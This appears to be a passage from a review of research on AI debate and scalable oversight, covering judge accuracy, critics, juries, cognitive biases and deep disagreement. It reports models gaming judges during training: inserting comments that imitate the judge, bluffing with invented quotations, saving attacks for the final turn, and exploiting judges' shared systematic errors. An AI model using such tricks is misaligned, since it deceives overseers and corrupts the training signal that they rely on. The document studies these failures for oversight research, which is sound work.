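Only the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. The first gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. It fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues treat that figure as the safer estimate.

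In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many right solutions as before. The critic might give an input that makes the proposed program fail, or point to a grid that the proposed rule does not fit. Such objections can be hard to find but easy to check, and the theory of debate relies on this.

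A reader objected online that a judge can raise its macro-F1 just by agreeing less often. In the example of 100 solutions, a judge who tossed a coin would score about 0.48 and beat the judge who accepts everything, although neither can tell a right solution from a wrong one. The researchers replied with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. Both judges would score 50% on it. Debate still led consultancy by 13 to 14 points in the same three pairings, so the gains don't seem to come from the choice of measure.

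### When a critic is worth having

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separate the successful pairings from the others. First, the critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic had almost no advantage or was slightly worse.

It isn't enough for the debater to be better at checking solutions than at writing them. The debaters had this advantage in all five pairings, solving 60% to 74% of the problems but scoring 76% to 91% when checking solutions.

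The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's objection. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges tended to summarise it as testimony instead. The gpt-oss judge usually checked solutions itself under consultancy, but did so much less once it could read a critic's opinion.

These results fit Kenton and colleagues' 2024 finding that step-by-step reasoning did not help judges. A judge's own checking helps only if the judge can do it well. Checking one specific objection is also easier than working through a whole problem.

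Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough. The conditions may also reflect general ability, since the successful pairings included the most capable models.

The researchers recommend testing for both conditions before relying on debate. Testing whether the critic is better than the judge requires problems with known answers, which developers don't have for the tasks where they most need help. They would have to test the critic on problems with known answers and hope that any advantage carries over to those tasks.

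It is also unclear how much the judges contributed. In the successful pairings, a judge's macro-F1 after hearing the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own. In an online update in June 2026, the researchers acknowledged that the judges might mostly be approving the critic's opinion. Judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, although those problems may also have been harder. A developer who trusted the critic could save money by using its opinion directly.

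A judge is usually needed because the critic may be dishonest, and this experiment hardly tested whether the judge could handle a dishonest critic. The reader who questioned macro-F1 also objected that the format was closer to an elaborate grading system than to adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial, since the critic could side with the proposer and both could win or both could lose. They chose this format for a fair comparison with a consultant that also picks its own answer. Their results are therefore good evidence that a second opinion from a stronger model can help a weak judge, but weak evidence that the judge could resist a critic trying to mislead it.

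### Rebuttals and one-sided defences

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. They suggest a shorter procedure in which one model answers, another criticises the answer once, and the judge decides.

In theory, debate relies on further rounds to narrow a long argument down to one step. On these tasks, the critic could often go straight to a failing input or a mismatched grid, so there was little to narrow down. Rebuttals might help more when arguments are longer.

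The June update also added competition mathematics, where debate's advantage depended on the baseline. For the gpt-oss pair, macro-F1 was 0.68 with consultancy and 0.75 with debate, but it was also 0.75 when the judge saw the solution with no defence or criticism. The proposer's defence had apparently made the judge too willing to agree, and the critic only offset that effect. Consultancy can therefore be a weak baseline even when the consultant chooses its own side.

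### Letting the experts resolve the disagreement

Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree at the start but could not change its position later. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two expert models change their answers during the discussion. The idea comes from mediation, in which a third party helps people reach agreement instead of ruling for one of them.

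In each round of Jiang and colleagues' protocol, two models try to identify the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five rounds. A weaker model then reads the discussion and gives a final answer. For comparison, the researchers also ran debates in which each model had to defend its first answer throughout.

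The experiments used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two experts was initially right. The table shows average accuracy across three sets of questions and two weak judges.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Each expert's case, written separately | 59.3% | 54.6% |
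| Cooperative discussion | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| The better expert's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Debate did badly, averaging 49.2% overall, which is about what a judge would get by picking between the experts' answers at random. Judges did better when they read two cases by experts who had not replied to each other. Cooperation averaged 62.1%, but most of its lead came from the second pair. Always accepting the better expert's first answer would have scored 64.6% overall, though a judge would not know in advance which expert was better.

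Jiang and colleagues also tested how the result changed with the judge's ability, using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts and adding GPT-4 as a stronger judge. Cooperation beat debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judge in each set of questions, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger judges. The researchers suggest that weak judges find it easier to verify an agreed answer, while stronger judges can learn from the conflict.

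A simpler explanation for why the judge's ability mattered so little to cooperation is that the experts had in effect decided the answer between them. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. If the experts agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never caught it.

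A cooperative protocol may be acceptable if the experts are honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume. For scalable oversight, it leaves out the main difficulty, because it gives up the protection against collusion that opposed rewards provide. In *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*, Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) also question whether the usual format is good enough.

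### Why a good judge can fail in training

The judges in these experiments assessed models that had not been trained on their verdicts. When verdicts are used as rewards, training changes the model in whatever way increases its reward, so a judge who does well in an experiment may do badly when used to train a model.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong solutions but almost none that end with the words "an independent reviewer has confirmed this". If only one wrong solution in a thousand ends that way, this weakness will barely affect the judge's test score. But if a model being trained against this judge produces such an ending by chance, it earns a reward and becomes more likely to do it again. Eventually most of its wrong solutions might end that way, and the judge would miss most of them. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

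A test can also underestimate debate. A critic that rarely changes the verdict on ordinary solutions may still be valuable if it exposes a trick whenever the other model tries one, because the other model then gains nothing from the trick. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues say their finding about rebuttals applies only to judging and not to training.

### Training with a critic in mathematics

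In 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested debate as a training method, using the generator and critic described in the opening section. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the mathematics problems by itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results and did not show them to the judge.

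One experiment compared debate with training in which the judge read the solution without criticism. One model was also trained on the true answers to see how much improvement was possible. On problems held back from training, the best accuracy was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and true answers.

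The difference at the peak is small, and it comes from only three training runs without a critic and four with one. The results after the peak matter more. With the judge alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, whereas accuracy stayed near its peak with debate. A developer without true answers cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that stays near its peak is safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

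The transcripts show how the model fooled the judge when there was no critic. By the time training was 30% complete, the model was inserting comments that imitated the judge or the critic in about 90% of its solutions. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model trained with debate did not learn to insert these comments, although it still took shortcuts.

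Debate was slower to train, partly because only half of the training examples taught the model to write solutions. The task also made the judge's job harder than the theory assumes. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and finding an error in the reasoning was not always enough because a flawed argument can still reach the right answer. The judge might have had to solve the problem independently.

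Kenton and colleagues also told the generator to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower but rose to a similar peak, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They call this a mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one that was given a bad instruction.

### Training with a weaker judge

To make the judge more dependent on the debaters, Kenton and colleagues stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. The model trained without a critic fooled this judge sooner than it had fooled the standard judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critic helped further, bringing accuracy close to what the standard judge had achieved with a critic but no reply.

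The reply had made no difference with the standard judge. This suggests a limit to Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add nothing. A judge does not need the other side's answer to a criticism it can check, but may have only that answer to rely on when it cannot.

The debates were poor. The critic learned to bluff against the weakened judge, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. The generator replied by making accusations and writing in capital letters. The extra round still improved the judge's decisions, but Kenton and colleagues had hoped for different behaviour from the debaters.

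### Critics that learn to win

In the main experiment, the critic's instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm solutions that were right. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was right, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Critics given openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way. This casts doubt on whether Elasky and colleagues' cooperative critic would stay cooperative if trained to win.

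Critics can also exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

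They contrast their results with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions before a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with harsh and unfounded criticism. In one version with four turns, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

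Solutions could improve while the judge got worse because training depends on which solutions get more reward than others. A harsh judge can therefore still be useful for training. If it accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones, right solutions still get five times as much reward on average. But its verdicts would be nearly useless to anyone who wanted to know whether a particular solution was right.

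Kenton and colleagues think the studies' results differ partly because of the problems they used. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems in their study, so they had to limit how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues' problems left more room for both the generator and the critic to improve. The word limits probably mattered too, but neither study varied all these features separately.

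Designing the rewards to match a theory may not prevent such problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language-model agents to play the prover–estimator game on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but they present their results as a study of misaligned incentives.

### Does the critic need training?

The research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that required fewer resources. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every combination. The researchers then calculated what would happen if each side chose its most successful response from a given number of attempts, using more attempts to represent more training.

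On programming problems and formal proofs, solutions chosen by the judge's score alone became less accurate as the number of attempts grew, a sign of judge hacking. Adding a critic reduced this effect. On logic puzzles, selection improved accuracy even without a critic. Letting the proposer reply to the critic helped on programming and logic but hurt on the proofs, where extra time to think was more useful than debate.

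Choosing the best critiques over ordinary ones made almost no difference, which suggests that developers could train only the solver. But in early experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that using a fixed critic gave results no better than the judge alone, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator.

Both findings could be true. Arcadia Alignment's method picks the best answer to each question separately, so it cannot find a trick that works across thousands of questions, such as imitating the judge. A fixed critic may be enough when a model only gets more attempts, but not when the model keeps learning new tricks. The main experiment also used only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from better critiques.

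Even a trained critic may have trouble guiding the judge to the correct verdict. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with rewards based on the true answers. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its initial verdict too rarely.

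## Judges who start from a wrong belief or a bias

The judges discussed so far went wrong because they lacked evidence or could not follow the reasoning. A judge may also go wrong by holding a mistaken opinion before the debate begins, or by reacting to features of an argument that have nothing to do with whether it is right.

A wrong starting belief is easier to fix than a bias. As with the experts who started from different priors, enough evidence will correct the belief if the judge weighs that evidence properly.

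Evidence may not help a judge who reads it in a biased way. Suppose a judge thinks a drug has only a 20% chance of working (odds of 1:4) and discounts anything that contradicts that view. This judge treats a favourable trial with a ratio of 4 as if its ratio were 2, but counts an unfavourable trial with a ratio of 1/4 in full. One trial of each kind should cancel out and leave the judge at 20%. Instead, the judge calculates:

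1:4 × 2 × 1/4 = 1:8, or about 11%.

Judges who start with a wrong belief have become more confident in it after seeing balanced evidence. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. It is a particular problem for debate, which gives both sides equal time.

This judge also differs from the experts in case B, who would defend their inferential standards if asked. Few people would defend giving a trial half its proper weight because they dislike the result, or trusting an argument because it is long. Most would call it a mistake if they noticed themselves doing it.

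### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied starting beliefs by recruiting 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptics. The judges assessed 121 specific claims that experts had checked against journal articles.

In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, using reference sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued for a single side, which was right about half the time. Judges gave an answer and their confidence in it before and after each of the 896 sessions. The table shows how often the judges' answers were right.

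| Judges | Before and after consultancy | Before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

The paper's summary reports improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, which are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, but its lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. The 4.7-point lead among sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and neither was the difference between the two groups (p = 0.13).

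The sceptics were also nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges before the debates, so the study is weaker evidence about wrong beliefs than it seems. A person's general view of the pandemic is a poor predictor of how accurately they judge specific claims. Rahman and colleagues give the example of someone who rightly believes that masks work but may still misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

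Judges who began with the wrong answer provide a more direct test. Those less than 40% confident in it switched to the right answer in 61.5% of debates, but those more than 70% confident switched in only 33.3%. Equally confident judges switched in 41.9% of consultancies, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Confident judges who began with the right answer were less likely to change to the wrong one after a debate (13.1%) than after consultancy (26.7%).

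Judges in consultancy seem to have been too easily persuaded. They switched answers 75% of the time when they were wrong and the consultant was right, but also 51% of the time when they were right and the consultant was wrong.

Rahman and colleagues also used the Brier score to measure how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The score is the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, so their stated confidence was only slightly more useful than a constant 50% after debates and less useful after consultancy.

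### Model judges with human personas

Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o judges personas that matched the human judges' demographics and beliefs about COVID-19. With debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%.

The researchers suggest that persona judges could supervise frontier models, but GPT-4o was both judge and debater, so the judge was no weaker than the debaters. It may also have already known many of the facts.

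The personas do not seem to have reproduced human biases either. After debates on the same claims, persona judges agreed with the human judges 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o without a persona (67.9%). Two judges with accuracies of 70.1% and 78.5% would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. If a persona judge makes few of the same mistakes as the person it imitates, we can't use it to learn whether debate would correct that person.

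### Beliefs about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which many people would start with a wrong belief. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably also think that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research on them. About half the judges began with the wrong general belief about their topic.

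The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words and no private source to quote from. The experiments included 507 human judgments. Each participant saw only one debate or consultancy, so they could not carry over anything learned in another session.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028), while it went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The debate percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. With a group of that size, the margin of error on the 57.6% is about ten points either way, so the result is consistent with the 50% that judges would get by guessing.

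The low starting point also makes the improvement look larger. If the debate had only made people abandon their opinions and guess, their accuracy would have risen from 41.3% to about 50%, a rise equal to more than half of the gain. The consultancy group started at 51.3% and could not have gained this way. Comparing final accuracy is therefore fairer. Debate led by about nine points on that measure, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance between groups this small.

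The result is still encouraging because debate corrected more judges than it misled, but it doesn't show that people can reliably tell which debater is right.

Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit transfers to related questions. For instance, a judge might read the debate about US policy and then answer a question about a supersonic aircraft's crash in 2000, which the debaters had not discussed. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% afterwards, with p = 1.0. The researchers adjusted their p-values for the number of tests they ran, which can raise the p-value of a weak result to 1. The experiment therefore provides no real evidence of transfer, though it doesn't rule it out.

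The researchers rely on final accuracy being nearly the same for related questions as for the debated ones. However, accuracy on related questions could plausibly have been anywhere from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so the researchers could have missed a large loss of benefit.

### Beliefs that experimenters give to models

Carro and colleagues measured human judges' beliefs, but they had to induce wrong beliefs in models, mainly through instructions. The table shows how often three of the models were right before and after a debate.

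| Judge | No induced belief | Instructed to hold the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 13.1% → 8.1% |

Without an induced belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and these models probably had most of the facts already.

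Claude Sonnet 4 judges with induced beliefs behaved like the biased judge in the drug example. Debate made judges with the right belief slightly more accurate (91.4% to 93.4%) and judges with the wrong belief less accurate. Consultancy had the opposite effects, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% for judges with the right belief and raising it from 11% to 21% for judges with the wrong one.

It is hard to know whether this is confirmation bias. The judges were told to answer from an assigned perspective but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its assigned view may have been following the first instruction, regardless of how it assessed the arguments. The human results are better evidence about wrong beliefs because nobody told the participants what to think.

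### When people know what the model thinks

Judges can also start with beliefs about the AI system itself. People who know that a model is usually right have reason to expect its next answer to be right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied whether such people can still catch the model's mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot (4.5 on average) than those who answered wrongly (5.6), and participants did best when they sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. This would improve their scores even if they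 couldn't spot the model's errors, but it wouldn't protect them from those errors once the model knew more than they did about everything.

In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, a language model answering alone was right 75% of the time. People who could talk to it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Another group also read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a one-turn debate. They were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

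In the main experiment, 106 freelancers spent several weeks answering questions on law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answers and could check them online, but there was no debate or conversation. Half also received questions from the model meant to guide their research. This guidance had no overall benefit, although the researchers had designed the study to detect an improvement of about 8 points. Participants in both groups became more confident in the model's answers after doing research, even when those answers were wrong.

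People who weigh evidence well should, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer as they learn more about it. Growing confidence therefore suggests that participants read what they found online as support for the model, unless that evidence was misleading. But the experiment varied only the guidance, not participants' trust in the model, so it cannot show how much of the problem that trust caused. Recchia and colleagues also say their results reveal little about more competitive methods, such as multi-turn debate.

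### Changing how an argument sounds

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested biased reading more directly in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026). In their debates about detective stories, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both debaters had read the story and were not allowed to invent facts. Each of the 369 judges saw one debate.

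The researchers rewrote some of one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. Some versions were longer or more technical, while others relied on faulty logic or a strong early impression. The side whose speeches were rewritten was right as often as it was wrong.

On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four kinds of change ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was significant by itself, and they did not clearly differ, so the study supports an overall effect but does not show which weakness matters most.

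The largest estimate, for longer speeches, may overstate the judges' bias toward length, because Liu and colleagues also added a supporting reason to those speeches, and a sensible judge might have given it some weight. They also kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges and moved none the other way. Unselected changes would probably have a smaller average effect, but a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked, so the selected changes are more relevant to debate training.

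Only 30% of judges correctly identified the rewritten side, and they were less likely than the others to choose it (48%, compared with 63%). Judges who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for judges who gave other reasons. Telling judges to look for such evidence might help, but those who thought to do so may already have been better judges.

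Liu and colleagues also report a much larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. Human judges may well be sensitive to speaking order, but the difference could also have arisen because the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first were easier to solve.

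### What these experiments leave untested

None of the four studies holds the evidence fixed while varying the standards judges use to weigh it. Liu and colleagues come closest, since most of their changes left the evidence alone, but they varied the speeches rather than the judges' standards. Rahman and colleagues compared judges whose different beliefs may come from different evidence, different standards or both. Carro and colleagues' human judges mostly lacked facts about topics they had never studied, so their errors are closer to case A than to case B.

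To test standards for weighing evidence directly, researchers would need two groups of judges who had the same information but had learned to weigh it differently. For example, both groups could read the same drug trials after one group had learned to discount any trial with many dropouts.

### Why systematic errors are worse than random ones

Biases matter more when debaters learn from the verdicts. Suppose every debate ends with a simple question for a person, and people answer 90% of such questions correctly.

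If the mistakes are random, each judge has a 10% chance of making one on any question. Adding judges then prevents most of the errors, since a majority of three would be wrong only 2.8% of the time and a majority of nine less than 0.1%. Even with a single judge, an honest debater wins nine debates in ten, so training rewards honesty.

Now suppose that everyone gets the same 10% of questions wrong every time. A majority vote of nine people is still wrong about all of them, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate toward one. If the debater can choose which of twenty steps the debate ends on, and each has a 10% chance of being a question that people get wrong, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the twenty is such a question. The honest debater can warn the judge, but a judge who shares the error may not believe the warning.

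In both cases the judges are 90% accurate on an ordinary test, so researchers can't detect judge hacking from that score. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that training pushes AI agents that do safety research towards the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

The argument matters to the theory of debate because many protocols end with a human judgement. Carro and colleagues cite *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, on how systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win. *Judge hacking* argues that judges must be reliable about every claim a debater could steer them towards, not just typical ones. A related paper, *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, along with others such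 as limited attention and contested values.

Buhl and colleagues draw the same distinction in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They expect random errors to average out during training, but worry about systematic ones, such as those caused by claims that play on emotions. Because a model would imitate human judges during training, their case needs limits on how far human judgments systematically differ from the truth and how far the model's judgments systematically differ from the humans'. They do not know how low these limits must be.

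Some biases may be less dangerous in debate than in consultancy. If judges prefer long speeches, the honest debater can write long speeches too, and the advantage may cancel out. The reward then depends partly on style, which slows training but does not consistently favour lies. A wrong belief about the subject, however, helps only the debater who agrees with it, and the honest debater cannot use it without becoming dishonest. Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side at a time, so their experiment does not show what happens when both debaters exploit the same weakness.

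### Diverse juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose juries as one way to reduce judge hacking. A jury helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges from different backgrounds are each systematically wrong on 10% of questions, independently of one another. A majority of them will be wrong on about 2.8% of questions.

This works less well against a debater who can search for weak points. With twenty steps to choose from, the debater has a 43% chance of finding one that fools the majority. That is down from 88%, but still far too high for a system that people need to trust.

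Larger juries can also make shared errors worse. If each person has a 60% chance of being misled by an argument, the majority of a three-person jury will be misled 65% of the time, and the majority of a nine-person jury 73% of the time.

Carro and colleagues got the best result in their human experiments by combining judges' verdicts. They calculated what groups of earlier participants would have decided, rather than running a separate experiment on voting. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards (p = 0.028). With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

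Most of this rise comes from the debate, which changed the voters' minds before they voted. The individual judges in the pooled debate and discussion groups were right 61.3% of the time afterwards, so voting seems to have added between one and four points. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach only about 67% by majority vote, because small groups gain little from voting when each member is only slightly better than chance.

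Discussion did not improve the accuracy of human judges, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after discussion. It sometimes made model judges less accurate. In panels of three copies of one model, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when the panel had to reach a consensus. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority.

Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels, in which seven judges used different models and personas, from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), but slightly lowered the accuracy of seven copies of the same model. Increasing panel size from three to seven made no significant difference. Carro and colleagues varied the models and personas together, so either could have caused the improvement. They also did not test voting in mixed panels.

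Different models can make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), small language models judged whether answers were correct. The best of ten possible three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single model, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. According to the paper, choosing judges with different errors requires knowing where each one goes wrong. Developers don't know this for the questions they need a jury to answer.

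Human juries may be more diverse, and voting takes little enough effort to be worth using. But these experiments tested juries against fixed arguments. They did not include debaters trained to find the claims that a particular jury would get wrong, which is the situation that matters for judge hacking.

### Letting a debate end without an answer

Another remedy is to accept a verdict only when there is good reason to trust it, such as the judge's high confidence. In Carro and colleagues' human experiments, judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% overall, but only 27.6% of verdicts met that standard. This filter may also be easy to exploit, since a debater could learn to make judges confident in wrong answers. Rahman and colleagues found that their judges were most overconfident when they reported confidence above 80%.

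*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a rule that does not depend on the judge's confidence. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to defeat her. Bob may replace the human answers to up to a share ε of all questions with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would still succeed under any pattern of errors within that limit.

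Suppose Alice's case for a drug depends entirely on people's judgment that a trial's dropouts do not matter. Bob can put that question in his set, reverse the answer and win. Alice would need other arguments that still hold if people are wrong about dropouts. If she can defend neither the claim nor its opposite in this way, the outcome of the debate should be "undecided".

The rule depends heavily on what "all questions" means. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet and wrong about most of the strange ones that trained debaters put to them. Developers can read the debates to see which questions the debaters ask, and could have the system report uncertainty when those questions look too different from the ones that people have answered reliably. But somebody would still have to decide which differences matter, and even a question that looks familiar can mislead people.

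Bob's set could also be too large to write down. The post suggests using a saved copy of Bob, which indicates whether he would reject the answer to each question and keeps no memory of the exchange. Developers can test the copy on ordinary questions to check that it does not reject too many answers. However, the copy would have to work out which answers to reject before seeing how the debate develops.

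A reader of the post raised a more basic problem. Any one subject accounts for a tiny share of the questions people answer, so Bob might be able to reject every human judgment about it. If questions about drug trials make up less than 1% of the total, a limit of 1% would let him defeat any claim about a drug that Alice could not prove without human judgment. A lower limit would let him reject fewer judgments, but it would also protect against fewer real errors.

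The same reader asked how anyone could measure people's error rate on questions with no known answers. One reply was that developers could sometimes compare ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams. Another was that they could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The second method bases the limit on what developers want the system to do, and people's actual error rate may be higher than that limit.

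## Whether a debate can settle which standard to use

In case B, everyone has seen every trial, but the proponent gives the large trial a likelihood ratio of 4, while the sceptic gives it 1 because of its dropouts. Starting from even odds, the proponent ends up at 80% and the sceptic at 50%. If neither has made a mistake, the judge has to decide how much such a trial should count. A debate can help only if the debaters can give reasons for one weighting that the judge has grounds to accept. Some philosophers think no such reasons exist in the hardest disputes.

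### Fogelin's argument

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, Fogelin (2005, first published in 1985) argues that people cannot settle some disagreements by argument, even if they reason well.

1. To argue for a claim is to offer grounds that the other person accepts or would accept after checking.
2. Arguing therefore requires shared beliefs and preferences in the background, and shared ways of settling disputes.
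3. The less of this background two people share, the less they can argue at all.
4. Some disagreements come from a clash between the background commitments themselves, which Fogelin calls framework propositions.
5. Stating these commitments openly does not help, because a whole system of beliefs and practices supports each one.
6. No rational procedure can therefore resolve such disagreements.

Fogelin illustrates the first two steps with a man who explains his route by saying that he wants to pick up the fish last. Someone objects that the ice cream will melt. The exchange works because both people know the roads and prefer fresh fish and frozen ice cream, though neither says so. Similarly, two baseball fans who disagree about a player's record can look it up if they both trust record books.

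The third step also applies to criticism. To call someone biased or pig-headed is to say that they are ignoring reasons they would accept in other cases. The charge makes no sense if they never accepted reasons of that kind.

His main example of a deep disagreement is affirmative action. Opponents object that quotas burden some people who never gained from discrimination and help others who never suffered from it. Supporters reply that one group discriminated against another, so the debt is between groups. The two sides could agree on all the history and statistics and still disagree, because one assumes that only individuals have moral claims and the other that groups have them too.

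Fogelin quotes Wittgenstein's remark that "At the end of reasons comes persuasion." If the remark is right, it would be a serious problem for AI debate, because debaters trained to persuade would still lead the judge to a verdict after they had no more reasons to give.

His conclusion covers fewer cases than it may seem to. He says that deep disagreements need not be common, and that a heated or unresolvable disagreement may not be deep. People can also disagree deeply on one subject and argue normally about others. For example, someone who thinks conservation is impious because the second coming is imminent might still be an expert on leases.

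By this standard, the disagreement in case B is not very deep. Both experts trust the trial records, use the same statistics and think that trials are a good way to test drugs. They would be closer to a deep disagreement if one of them consulted an oracle instead of relying on trials. Guido Melchior would drop the notion of deep disagreement, arguing that philosophers analyse a technical term as if it were an everyday concept. For a debate, how much the parties share matters more than whether their disagreement counts as deep.

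### Suspending judgment

Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, replies that two people can also resolve a disagreement by both suspending judgment. Suppose they disagree about who won the 1955 World Series, and each finds support in a different but equally trustworthy encyclopedia. Until they have a reason to distrust one of the books, both should suspend judgment, which ends their disagreement without establishing who won.

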